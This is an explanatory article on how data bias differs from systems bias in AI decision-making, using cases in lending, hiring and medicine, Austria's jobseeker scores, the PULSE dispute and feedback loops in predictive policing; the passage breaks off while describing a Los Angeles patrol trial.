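# Data bias and systems bias in AI decision-making: how they differ and why reinforcing bias resists technical fixes

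## How does data bias differ from systems bias?

Banks, employers, hospitals and government offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, medical treatment or a visit from a fraud investigator. Most of these systems rely on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in records of past cases and an organisation applies those patterns to new people. Data bias occurs when such a system treats one group worse than another because its records misrepresent the people or outcomes it judges. The system can also treat a group worse when its records are accurate, because its outputs reproduce an inequality in society, and this is called systems bias. Systems bias becomes reinforcing bias when the system's decisions change later data, or people's circumstances, in ways that sustain or widen the inequality.

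The distinction matters mostly because it affects which fixes work. Better records can correct data bias, but they may only make the measurement of systems bias more precise without reducing it.

### From past records to a decision

A lender that wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay starts with its files on, say, 10,000 old loans. Each file holds facts known at the time of the application (income, debts, years at the same address) and records whether the borrower repaid. These files are the training data. The recorded outcome that the lender wants to predict, here "defaulted" or "repaid", is the label. Training software adjusts a mathematical formula until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and the fitted formula is the model. For a new applicant, the model returns a score, such as a 12% chance of default.

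The lender has to choose a threshold, the score above which it refuses a loan. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them would default. That 10% is the base rate, the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true. Suppose that with a threshold of 20%, the system flags 150 people, of whom 60 would have defaulted. The other 90 are false positives, people the system flags who would have repaid. The 40 defaulters it misses are false negatives. A lower threshold would catch more of those 40 but turn away more people who would have repaid, and the lender cannot determine by arithmetic alone which mistake is worse.

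Many recorded facts are used as proxies, meaning that they stand in for something nobody recorded. A postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity, for example, or an arrest for a crime. *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Down and colleagues, 2021), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of "employment suitability". No database records this directly, so developers may infer it from previous pay, education, participation in certain sports or distance from the workplace. Using distance can disadvantage people from particular neighbourhoods. The draft adds that developers often use whatever data they can get rather than data that would suit the question better.

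Models also become less accurate as economies and populations change. Organisations respond by retraining them on newer records, which the models' own decisions often helped to produce.

### An error or an injustice

"Bias" has a statistical sense and a moral one, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

In statistics, bias is systematic error. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), the final version of the NIST document, contrasts it with random error, which may distort any single result but balances out on average. *Bias does not equal bias* (Lopez, 2021) gives the example of a thermometer next to a heater, which reads too warm every time, so averaging a thousand readings does not remove the error.

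The moral sense of bias concerns unfair treatment. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) summarises an influential version that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum developed in the 1990s. On their definition, a technology is biased if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. A systematic error with no unfair outcome does not qualify, and neither does a one-off injustice. The paper describes discrimination as unfair when it denies someone a good, or imposes something undesirable, on "unreasonable or inappropriate" grounds.

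Lopez objects that this leaves "unreasonable" and "inappropriate" undefined, and proposes using anti-discrimination law to define them. A skew is then undesirable if it follows a protected characteristic, a trait such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination. This test is more precise but, as Lopez admits, it misses some harms. Poverty is not a protected characteristic in the EU directives or the US statutes, so a model that marks people down for being poor passes unless the harm also tracks a trait the law names. The alternative is a mathematical definition of fairness, but there are many such definitions and they conflict.

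US courts recognise "disparate impact", which Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues describe as a neutral-looking policy that disproportionately harms a group with a protected trait. A policy can fit that description even if nobody has measured anything wrongly, so bias in one sense can occur without bias in the other.

### A skin-cancer detector and a promotion record

Suppose developers train a program to classify moles as cancerous or harmless using only photographs of white skin. The Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine's *Bias in Artificial Intelligence* points out that skin colour affects how diseases look. A pattern that separates melanoma from a harmless mole on pale skin may therefore fail on dark skin. This Is Gendered's *Artificial intelligence* raises the same concern about skin thickness and body hair. The program would probably miss more cancers (false negatives) among patients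 unlike those in the photographs, though how many more would depend on the program.

An overall accuracy figure can hide the failure. If 95 of every 100 test photographs show white skin and the detector gets 97% of those right, it will score nearly 95% overall even if it is right only half the time on the other five.

This is a fairly pure case of data bias. A biopsy can usually establish whether a mole is cancerous, and dark-skinned patients want the same thing from the detector as everyone else. If the developers add enough correctly diagnosed photographs of dark skin, the gap should shrink.

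Suppose a company wants to hire people who will rise through its ranks. Its personnel files cover 600 men and 400 women, and every entry is correct. Within five years of joining, 240 of the men (40%) and 100 of the women (25%) were promoted. A model trained on these files to predict promotion within five years will give women lower scores on average, and those scores may be accurate predictions for this company. Ten times as many files from the same company would only make the estimates of the two promotion rates more precise.

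The threshold then widens the gap. If the model uses only an applicant's sex, and the company interviews anyone with at least a 30% predicted chance of promotion, it will interview every man and no women. A gap of 40% to 25% in the files becomes 100% to 0% on the interview list, and the one woman in four who would have earned promotion is a false negative. Real models use many more facts, so the split is less extreme, but any threshold can turn a difference of degree into a yes or a no.

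Deleting the column for sex often fails to remove bias, because other details, such as a career break, a college or a sport, can act as proxies for it. Schwartz, Down and colleagues mention that software can also infer such traits from browsing history. More generally, they say that datasets which reflect the real world may still carry "entrenched historical and societal biases".

The promotion files are invented, but a documented case from Austria has the same structure. In autumn 2018 the country's public employment service, the AMS, announced a system to sort jobseekers by their prospects. According to Lopez, the designers applied logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities, to case histories from 2015 onwards. They looked at who had found at least three months' work within seven months, and who had found at least six months' work within 24. The resulting scores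 placed people in group A (high chances), B (medium) or C (low). All else equal, a person's score was lower if they were female, had a disability, had childcare responsibilities, were a citizen of a non-EU country, or were over 30, and being over 50 lowered it more heavily.

Lopez reads the deduction for women as a correct, if simplified, picture of a labour market that disadvantages them. Two jobseekers who differed only in sex did have different success rates. The problem was that the AMS, for efficiency, planned to concentrate its own help on group B and pass group C to outside agencies. A woman over 50 with children to look after and a non-EU passport could collect enough deductions to lose full support, for the same reasons that made it hard for her to find work. The AMS could have used the same accurate data to prioritise group C instead.

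### Amazon's CV-screening tool

Other cases cannot be classified as only data bias or only systems bias. The best known is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and abandoned. Dastin (2018) reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five people familiar with the project. A team began building programs in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. It eventually made 500 models for different jobs and locations, each covering about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The models were trained on CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men.

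By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Engineers edited the programs to treat these terms neutrally, but the tool might still have discriminated in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

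Dastin reports that the CVs came mostly from men, as one would expect in a male-dominated industry. He does not report that Amazon's recruiters were prejudiced, though people often retell the story as software copying their prejudice. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote that a tool which seeks CVs resembling its training set is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. Her argument does not depend on the recruiters being prejudiced.

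Whether the Amazon case counts as data bias or systems bias depends on what the data were supposed to measure. The archive was presumably an accurate record of who had applied, so a tool that carried its imbalance forward showed systems bias. But the archive held little evidence of what a good female engineer's CV looks like, just as the photographs of white skin held little evidence about dark skin, and that is data bias. If recruiters had turned away able women, both descriptions would apply to a single column of the spreadsheet, because "hired" or "rejected" would accurately record prejudiced decisions but misrepresent ability. The same would be true of the promotion files above if the managers had passed over women who deserved promotion.

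The project also had defects other than bias. Dastin's sources said that the tool often recommended unqualified people and returned results almost at random, so even perfect gender balance would not have made it useful.

### Rival vocabularies

"Systems bias" is not a settled term. Other writers use "societal", "systemic", "institutional" or "historical" bias for similar ideas, and they do not all set the same boundaries.

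Friedman and Nissenbaum classify biases by how they arise. Pre-existing bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that exist independently of the software, including those of individual designers. Technical bias comes from design constraints, such as having to express qualitative human matters as numbers. Emergent bias appears only in use, typically after the users or their values have changed. Friedman and colleagues cite American educational software that rewards competition and so disadvantages pupils from more cooperative cultures. The promotion model clearly has pre-existing bias. The skin-cancer detector is harder to classify, but its bias would fit the emergent category rather well if its makers designed it for a clinic with only white patients and later sold it elsewhere.

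Lopez classifies bias by whether the data deviate from reality and, if they do, whether social inequality explains the deviation. The Austrian system contained all three of her types. Using records from before COVID-19 to predict the job market after it was a technical bias. Offering only two options for gender, when Austria recognises more, was a socio-technical bias, an error caused by social inequality. The deduction for women was a societal bias, which is not an error because the data match reality. Lopez holds that better data, a better label or a better model can in theory fix technical and socio-technical bias, while societal bias requires changing how people use the system, or possibly banning it.

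Lopez's middle category is useful because bias with social causes is not always systems bias. She includes in it an American health-care program whose developers used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for medical need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. Although inequality caused this, it was still an error, and a better label could reduce it. Lopez concedes that the boundaries between her categories blur. The two-option gender field could equally be classed as societal bias, because it accurately reflects a society that mostly recognises two genders. Choosing between these classifications means choosing which version of reality the data should match.

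NIST classifies bias by type of cause. Systemic bias comes from institutional procedures that favour some groups, and it can arise without conscious prejudice when the majority follows existing rules. Statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative samples and modelling errors. Human bias comes from mental shortcuts, including an official's tendency to trust a computer's output.

| Scheme | Nearest to data bias | Nearest to systems bias | Awkward fit |
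|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | Technical, in part | Pre-existing | Emergent |
| Lopez | Technical and socio-technical | Societal | Cases on the blurred boundary |
| Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | Statistical and computational | Systemic | Human |

The columns match only loosely. NIST says that systemic biases are present in datasets, so a photo archive that lacks images of dark skin because medicine neglected dark-skinned patients would have both systemic and statistical bias. NIST also lists feedback loops (reinforcing bias), in which a system's output changes something that later becomes its input, under statistical and computational bias rather than systemic bias.

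Some critics reject the whole vocabulary of bias. In an entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Abeba Birhane reports the complaint that even "algorithmic bias" is too abstract, because it makes racism or misogyny sound palatable and makes harm look like an accidental side effect for which nobody is responsible.

### The argument over LeCun's remark

In June 2020 these differences in meaning led to a public quarrel. Sachit Menon, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues had released PULSE, a program that takes a low-resolution portrait and generates sharp faces that match the portrait when reduced to the same resolution. When a Twitter user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it returned the face of a white man. It also gave Samuel L. Jackson blonde hair and Asian women white features, according to VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*.

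Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased." He said one program had been trained on mostly white faces, and that the same program trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

LeCun gave his reasons in exchanges collected by The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. Seven years earlier, he said, engineers had mostly chosen by hand which features of an image a system would use, and those choices were a primary cause of bias. Newer systems took in raw pixels through generic designs, and choosing one design over another would not bias the results towards people of a certain type. That left data as the main source of bias, and he thought the efficient remedy was to equalise how often each category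 of example appeared in training. He denied ever having blamed data alone, and listed five causes: the data, the features, the model's architecture, its objective (the quantity that training tries to optimise) and how people deploy it.

The makers of PULSE also blamed the imbalance in their data. *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room* reported that when they trained it on a more diverse collection, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%. LeCun was at least partly right about this one program.

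His critics objected for different reasons. El Mahdi El Mhamdi made the technical point that even if the program were trained on the entire American population, the choice between penalising average error and penalising median error could still change how many faces came out white. Charles Isbell argued that a focus on data excuses designers from examining their own assumptions. Gebru went further than either. According to *Representing the Underrepresented*, she holds that such bias arises within a context of social disparities, and that removing it from AI means addressing those disparities.

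El Mhamdi's point deserves more attention than it got, because it resembles the threshold problem in hiring. Many different sharp faces could match the same blurred one. If most of the matching faces in a representative collection are white, a program that returns only the most likely match will return a white face nearly every time, and a minority in the data will almost vanish from the output. LeCun tacitly allowed for this by proposing to equalise the categories, which deliberately departs from the proportions in the population. Alex Rubinsteyn replied to him that this is an algorithmic choice too.

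Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, observes that the participants implicitly meant very different things by "bias". That seems right, and it explains why so much of the argument failed to address what the other side meant. If bias means systematic error, LeCun was saying that distorted records produce distorted outputs, which hardly anyone would deny. But his sentence is badly incomplete if bias means unfairness, as the Austrian jobseeker scores show. Zajko also objects that blaming data can place the source of bias outside AI, and therefore outside the developers' job. LeCun's list of five causes partly meets this objection because it includes deployment, but he gave the list after his original sentence, and far fewer people remember it.

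In August 2026, *AI bias isn't just an error in the algorithm*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, was still arguing that technical fixes often treat bias as a property of the model when much of it originates elsewhere.

### A test to apply

When a system is reported to be biased, it helps to ask whether perfectly accurate, representative data would remove the problem. This question is useful only once it is clear what the data should be accurate about and whom it should represent.

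The answers are easy for the skin-cancer detector (cancer, and everyone who might use it), and better data would remove most of the problem. The health-care program's bias also counts as data bias, provided its developers replace cost with a sound measure of illness. Better data would not fix the promotion model or the Austrian scores, because accurate records produced the skew. For Amazon's tool, the answer depends on what the data records. Perfect records of whom Amazon hired would change little, but perfect records of who could do the job might change a lot. No employer has that second kind of record, because employers never see rejected applicants at work.

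Even with representative data, PULSE might still have made many of its faces white, partly because of how the program chose among plausible answers. A "no" on the test therefore shows that cleaning the records will not be enough, but it does not prove that society is the whole cause.

In *How "Unbiased" AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, a 2020 letter prompted by the quarrel, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches machine learning, argued that a system built to help lenders could lead to biased outcomes even if its developers found "purely unbiased data." Somebody checking such a system would have to look beyond the data to which outcome the lender chose to predict, where it set the threshold, and what happens afterwards to the people it turns down.

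## How can a system's own decisions make bias grow?

A lender that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so its records lack that outcome. The refusal may also leave the applicant poorer when she next applies. Both effects influence the lender's model the next time the lender retrains it. This feedback loop can turn systems bias into reinforcing bias.

A loop can keep an inequality the same size however often it runs, or it can amplify it, and much of the writing on the subject doesn't distinguish the two. Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society*, offer a toy model in which each round multiplies the bias by a factor β. If β is 1.1, the bias reaches about 2.6 times its original size after ten rounds. If β is 1, the bias never changes. They take β to be typically above 1, because researchers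 have found models that exaggerate the bias in their training data, but they do not measure growth over successive rounds. Whether β exceeds 1 depends on how the loop works.

### Five ways for a decision to feed back

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions and sorted feedback loops into five types, based on which part of the process a decision changes. They point out that lending can involve all five at once, so it is a convenient example throughout.

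In the sampling loop, a system's decisions change who appears in its later data. If a bank refuses most applicants from one neighbourhood, other residents may stop applying. Pagan and colleagues also mention voice assistants that work less well for non-native speakers. Frustrated users give up, the manufacturer then collects recordings mostly from native speakers, and the next version may work even less well for non-native speakers. This loop affects representation bias, which means that the data contain too little about some group.

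The model loop also affects representation bias. Here the rejected people did apply, and the bank has their forms, but it gets labels only for the people it accepted. Researchers call outcomes "selective labels" when an organisation knows them only for people who received a certain decision. Employers face the same problem, and so do police forces that discover crime only where they patrol.

The feature loop changes the recorded facts about a person. A borrower who repays gets a higher credit score and one who defaults gets a lower one, so the decision to lend changes a number the bank will use next time. In the outcome loop, the decision changes the label. A bank that considers a borrower risky may charge her more interest, and the larger payments make her more likely to default. Pagan and colleagues link both loops to measurement bias, in which a recorded quantity is a poor proxy. That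 seems right for the credit score but a little strained for the default, since it did happen. The default is a poor proxy only if the bank wants to know whether she would have repaid at the ordinary rate.

In the individual loop, a system's decisions change the person they affect. The classification's main example is a news feed that shifts its readers' opinions. In lending, a refusal might stop a plumber from buying a van and reduce what she can afford to repay next year. This loop affects historical bias, where the data correctly describe a world that earlier unfair decisions helped to make. Data bias can become systems bias in this way. The bank may have refused the plumber because of a mistake in her file, but a year later her income really is lower, and correcting the file will not restore it.

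People also deliberately change their behavior to get better results from these systems. Some applicants open several credit lines to raise their credit score without becoming better able to repay. Pagan and colleagues call this an adversarial feature loop.

### Two districts, with 60 and 40 recorded crimes

The feedback loop that researchers have analysed most closely comes from predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur and police send patrols there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop with coloured balls in an urn. One officer covers two districts, and the urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of that colour. Districts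 therefore get patrols in proportion to their recorded crimes, and a district without a patrol adds no records that day.

The model assumes that a patrol finds crime at the district's true rate, which rules out prejudice by officers. The goal is only to match each district's share of patrols to its share of crime.

Suppose the records show 60 crimes in North and 40 in South, perhaps because an earlier police chief patrolled North more heavily. A patrol actually has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either district. Of the next 1,000 patrols, about 600 go to North and find 60 crimes, while 400 go to South and find 40. The records now show 120 and 80, the same 60:40 ratio. Every new entry is accurate, but the records still wrongly suggest that crime is more common in North. North's share of the patrols has not changed, so the bias has persisted without growing. The gap between the two counts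 has doubled from 20 to 40, which might look like amplification on a chart, but only because the totals have doubled.

Luck can shift the split in any single run. Ensign and colleagues use a theorem by Henrik Renlund to show that North's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with 60 balls for North and 40 for South, the standard deviation is about 5 percentage points, and South ends up ahead in roughly one run in fifty. If it starts with only 6 and 4, luck matters more and South ends up ahead in about a quarter of runs. North's average share is 60% in both cases, and nothing in the process pulls the split towards 50:50, however long it runs.

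If the true crime rates differ, the system amplifies that real difference. Ensign and colleagues prove that when patrols have a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, all the patrols eventually go to the 11% district, although its fair share is only about 52%. The original records don't affect which district this is, so if South has the 11% rate, the patrols will end up there even though North began with more recorded crime.

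The drift can be very slow, though. Leaving luck aside, South would need about 65,000 patrols just to draw level with North, or nearly 180 years at one patrol a day. The drift is much faster when the districts differ more. If patrols find crime 20% of the time in South and 10% in North, South draws level after about 550 patrols and reaches its correct share of two-thirds after about 2,800. Its share then keeps growing, because nothing in the process stops it at the correct level.

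All this assumes that police divide patrols between districts in proportion to recorded crime. Ensign and colleagues describe PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles and other cities have used, as sending officers each day to the areas with the highest predicted crime. In the two-district case, such a rule sends every patrol to North. With equal true rates of 10%, the records reach 70 and 40 after 100 patrols and 160 and 40 after 1,000, so North's share of recorded crime rises from 60% to 80%. South's count cannot rise because no patrols go there. The false skew grows from the start even though the true rates are equal, and it would grow just as fast if South had twice as much crime as North.

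### Discounting what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues propose a simple repair for the urn. When a patrol finds a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two balls differ in colour. With the urn at 60:40, she keeps 40% of what she finds in North and 60% of what she finds in South. The chance that a day produces a new North record is then 0.6 × 10% × 0.4, or 2.4%, and the chance for South is the same, at 0.4 × 10% × 0.6. Both products include both patrol shares, so only a difference in true crime rates could make one area gain records faster. North's false lead therefore shrinks as a share of the total, from 60:40 to about 110:90 after 100 kept records and about 560:540 after 1,000.

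Statisticians do something similar in surveys, giving less weight to answers from people who were more likely to be sampled. A police force could likewise keep all its records and weight them, which would waste less information.

To test the repair, Ensign and colleagues used data from Oakland, California. One area had 609 past incidents on record and another had 379, but the estimated rates of drug incidents were closer, at 3.69 and 2.82 a day, so the busier area's correct share of patrols was 56.7%. In 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 days each, the ordinary urn moved towards sending every patrol to the busier area, while the repaired one settled near the correct share. They then filtered the records going into an implementation of PredPol without altering the program. Over 300 simulated years, the unfiltered forecasts varied widely from run to run. The filtered forecasts stayed near the right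 ratio but were still very noisy.

The repair works only if patrols sometimes visit both districts. Under the rule that always chooses North, the officer would discard everything she found and the records would stay at 60:40. The repair also relies on patrols finding crime at the true rate. If officers search more people in North for the same behaviour, the discount corrects for how often they visit but not for the extra searches. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution might fail once discovered and reported crimes stop tracking the true rates.

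Residents' crime reports weaken the feedback loop because they come in from South whether or not an officer is there. Suppose the records give equal weight to residents' reports and patrol discoveries, and both follow the true crime rates. If the districts have equal crime, the false 60:40 split fades to 50:50 without any repair. If crime rates differ, some error remains because patrols still add extra records wherever they go. With rates of 20% in South and 10% in North, the split settles with South receiving 73% of the patrols, more than the correct 67% but far from all of them. With rates of 11% and 10%, the error is only about one percentage point. Ensign and colleagues remove this error by discounting patrol discoveries and counting reports from the unvisited district in full.

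Victims or witnesses report around 80% of the crimes that come to police attention, and police at the scene report about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). An urn model that counts only crimes discovered by police therefore describes burglary and robbery poorly. It suits drug offences much better, since they seldom have a victim who calls the police.

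### The Oakland simulation

A 2016 study of drug offences by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, published in *Significance* magazine, made this loop famous. Lum summarised it in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. They applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug crimes that the Oakland police had recorded. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, they used records from 2010 to forecast where crime would occur in 2011.

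The algorithm treats crime somewhat like earthquakes. Each area has a steady background rate, and each recorded crime adds an increase that fades over the following days, as aftershocks do. The algorithm uses no information about race or income. For comparison, Lum and Isaac combined a national survey of drug use with census data to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* reported that West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard, both poor and mostly non-white, had 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as other neighbourhoods. Estimated drug use, however, was spread across the city. The algorithm would have sent patrols almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reported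 that the algorithm would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about even between the two groups.

Most of this is existing bias persisting, because the police records were skewed before anyone ran the algorithm and the forecasts carried the skew forward. Ensign and colleagues report that when Lum and Isaac also modelled extra policing that led to extra discoveries, the forecasts moved substantially away from the true crime rate. Lum and Isaac's study is limited by its assumption, which HRDAG acknowledges, that people commit drug crimes where they live, and a survey of users may be a poor guide to where dealing takes place. The study also did not involve any predictions that police had actually received, as The Markup (2021) points out.

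The companies had a stronger objection. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) recount in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* that PredPol said it used neither drug offences nor arrests to make its forecasts. Azavea, which made the rival product HunchLab, said its crime data came from victims' reports. Supporters of the technology also argued that patrols are meant to deter crime, so more patrols need not produce more records. If patrols do deter crime (field trials have given mixed results), they could lower the number of crimes recorded in the districts they visit, and the loop would tend to correct itself.

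### When some victims do not call the police

Akpinar and colleagues built a simulation that used only victims' reports, as the companies say their systems do. They based it on a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, which asked whether respondents had been victims of crime that year and whether they had told the police. Across the city's 19 districts, the share who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%.

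The district of Usaquén had the most victims for its size, 180 per 1,000 residents, but the lowest reporting rate, so the police would hear from only about 23 of them. Kennedy had fewer victims, 130 per 1,000 residents, but about 36 of them would report the crime. A forecast based only on the reports would wrongly give Kennedy the higher crime rate.

The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes with these rates, trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four of those years, and had it choose each day the 50 squares with the highest predicted crime on a one-kilometre grid. Over 50 runs, the model gave Usaquén only 20% of the hot spots it should have had, and Kennedy 126%. On average, a square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model would select it. A much simpler model based on moving averages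 produced similar errors.

The simulated patrols neither found nor prevented any crime, so there was no feedback loop. This is data bias, and Lum and Isaac's critics could fairly call it a different problem from runaway policing. But it makes residents' reports less reassuring than they seemed. In the urn model, reports pull the records towards the truth only if people in both districts are equally likely to report crime. Otherwise, they pull the records towards the wrong split, and Ensign and colleagues' repair would leave that error in place.

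Correcting for the missing reports is difficult. Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the truth, but the model often chose the wrong squares because the adjustment raises the forecast for every square in a district by the same factor. Doing better would require separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) takes the more limited approach of flagging areas whose reporting looks unusual compared with similar areas. It warns that flagging these areas does not estimate how much crime is missing from the data.

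Crime is not always more under-reported in poor or minority areas than elsewhere. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both people were Black, compared with 25–33% for other racial combinations.

### Baltimore, with reports and patrols together

A more recent simulation puts many of these pieces into one city.

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, replayed Baltimore's crime records from January 2019 for 300 days. Each simulated officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in her neighbourhood, and in half the settings residents also reported 40% of crimes. The researchers compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot mapping, which marks where recent crimes cluster, using a month of records in one version and a year or more in another.

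Both approaches produced feedback loops, so the problem does not begin with machine learning. PredPol was the fairer system on average, with the smallest gap in average police share between Black and white neighbourhoods in five of the eight settings. But its bias usually grew faster. Its patrols became more unevenly spread across individual neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the short-memory maps and three for the long-memory maps.

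The direction of the bias was less predictable. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. When it used all crimes, they shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings. The racial gap sometimes narrowed temporarily, but only because patrols were shifting from one group to the other, much as South passed through its correct share in the urn. Semsar and colleagues conclude that amplification can subside before it resumes. But they treated the police database as a complete list of crimes and ignored deterrence, so their results are better evidence of how the methods behave than of who in Baltimore would be over-policed.

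### When past prejudice helps the group it wronged

A model trained on biased past decisions doesn't always inherit their bias, despite the common phrase "bias in, bias out". Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that it can instead reverse the bias, and that the choice of label largely determines which happens.

Suppose 400 men and 400 women with identical CVs apply for a job. In the interviews, the manager notices something that isn't on the CVs and uses it to sort each sex into four groups of 100, with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of doing well in the job. The average is 50% for both sexes. The manager hires men with a chance of at least 40% but, out of prejudice, requires at least 60% from women. He hires 300 men, of whom 180 do well, and 200 women, of whom 140 do well. A model that sees only sex and the CV could learn three different things from these results.

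| Label | Records used | Men's score | Women's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did well in the job | People hired | 60% | 70% |
| Was hired | All applicants | 75% | 50% |
| Was hired and did well | All applicants, counting those rejected as failures | 45% | 35% |

The model that predicts performance among the people hired favours women, because women had to meet a higher standard to be hired. If the manager had demanded 80% from them, their score would have risen to 80%. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. Models that predict the other two labels reproduce the manager's prejudice, and become harsher towards women as that prejudice increases.

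The police records in the urn resemble the last row of the table. An unpatrolled district adds no crimes to the count, just as rejected applicants add no successes, so missing evidence counts as evidence that nothing happened.

Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on New York's stop-and-frisk records for 2008–2013, which include over 350,000 searches. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model, to represent what an officer sees but a database lacks. Then they selectively removed searches to simulate officers with different degrees of prejudice. As the simulated prejudice against Black people increased, a model trained on whether searches had found contraband put fewer Black people in the half it rated riskier, because prejudiced officers search Black people on weaker grounds and so find contraband less often. Models trained on the other two kinds of label put more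 Black people in that half.

The reversal requires a manager who knows something the model does not and whose prejudice takes a particular form, holding one group to a different standard. The outcome used as the label must also be accurate. If supervisors mark down women's work, or officers plant evidence, the label is itself biased. Reversal also does not make a model accurate, since the women's score of 70% is further from the true 50% than the men's 60%. Companies may not choose reversal, either. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) finds that firms in highly discriminatory environments do better over time, on average, with the algorithm that passes bias on.

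With selective labels, retraining tends to correct mistakes in a group's favour but can leave mistakes against it in place. If the company relies on the 70% score and hires women without interviewing them, about half will do well, and the next model will lower its estimate. But if a model wrongly gives women a low score, the company rejects them and never collects the evidence that would prove the score wrong.

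### Loops that reduce bias

Pagan and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they simulated their five loops in an online recommender with 1,000 users in two groups. The program showed an item to anyone whose predicted interest exceeded 50%, and in the model loop it learned only from the people who saw the item. Its errors soon fell to nearly zero for the more interested group but took far longer to disappear for the other group, where they did so only because noise in the data occasionally led the program to show those users the item.

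Three of the loops created or increased bias. In the sampling loop, users who received no recommendation left, and the less interested group shrank from 504 people to 89. The individual loop pushed the two groups' interests further apart. The outcome loop made clicks a less accurate measure of what people liked, until predictions were off by about 20 percentage points in opposite directions for the two groups.

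The feature loop reduced bias. Both groups were equally interested on average, but the program initially underestimated one group's interest by 20 percentage points. Each round replaced some of the faulty information with accurate information about what users wanted, and after 50,000 steps the underestimate had almost disappeared. Baumann (2025) later wrote in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that loops can "reinforce, amplify, or occasionally mitigate bias". The simulations do not show how often loops mitigate bias, because the researchers chose the starting conditions for each one. If a feature loop updated people's records with distorted information, its estimates would not necessarily become more accurate.

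## Has growing bias been measured outside simulations?

Researchers have measured only parts of this growth outside simulations. People became more biased after working with a biased program, and models became more biased when retrained on their own output. No study seems to have followed a working system, such as a lender's or a police force's, through several rounds of retraining and found the inequality growing. Two randomised trials of police patrols come closest to real use, but both tested a narrower question than whether bias grows.

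### Patrols in Los Angeles and Pittsburgh

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a trial that the Los Angeles police ran in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. On each of 510 test days, a police analyst marked 20 target areas, each 500 feet square, and an algorithm of the type used in the Oakland simulation marked 20 of its own. The algorithm forecast burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. Officers received one of the two maps at random and did not know how it had been made.

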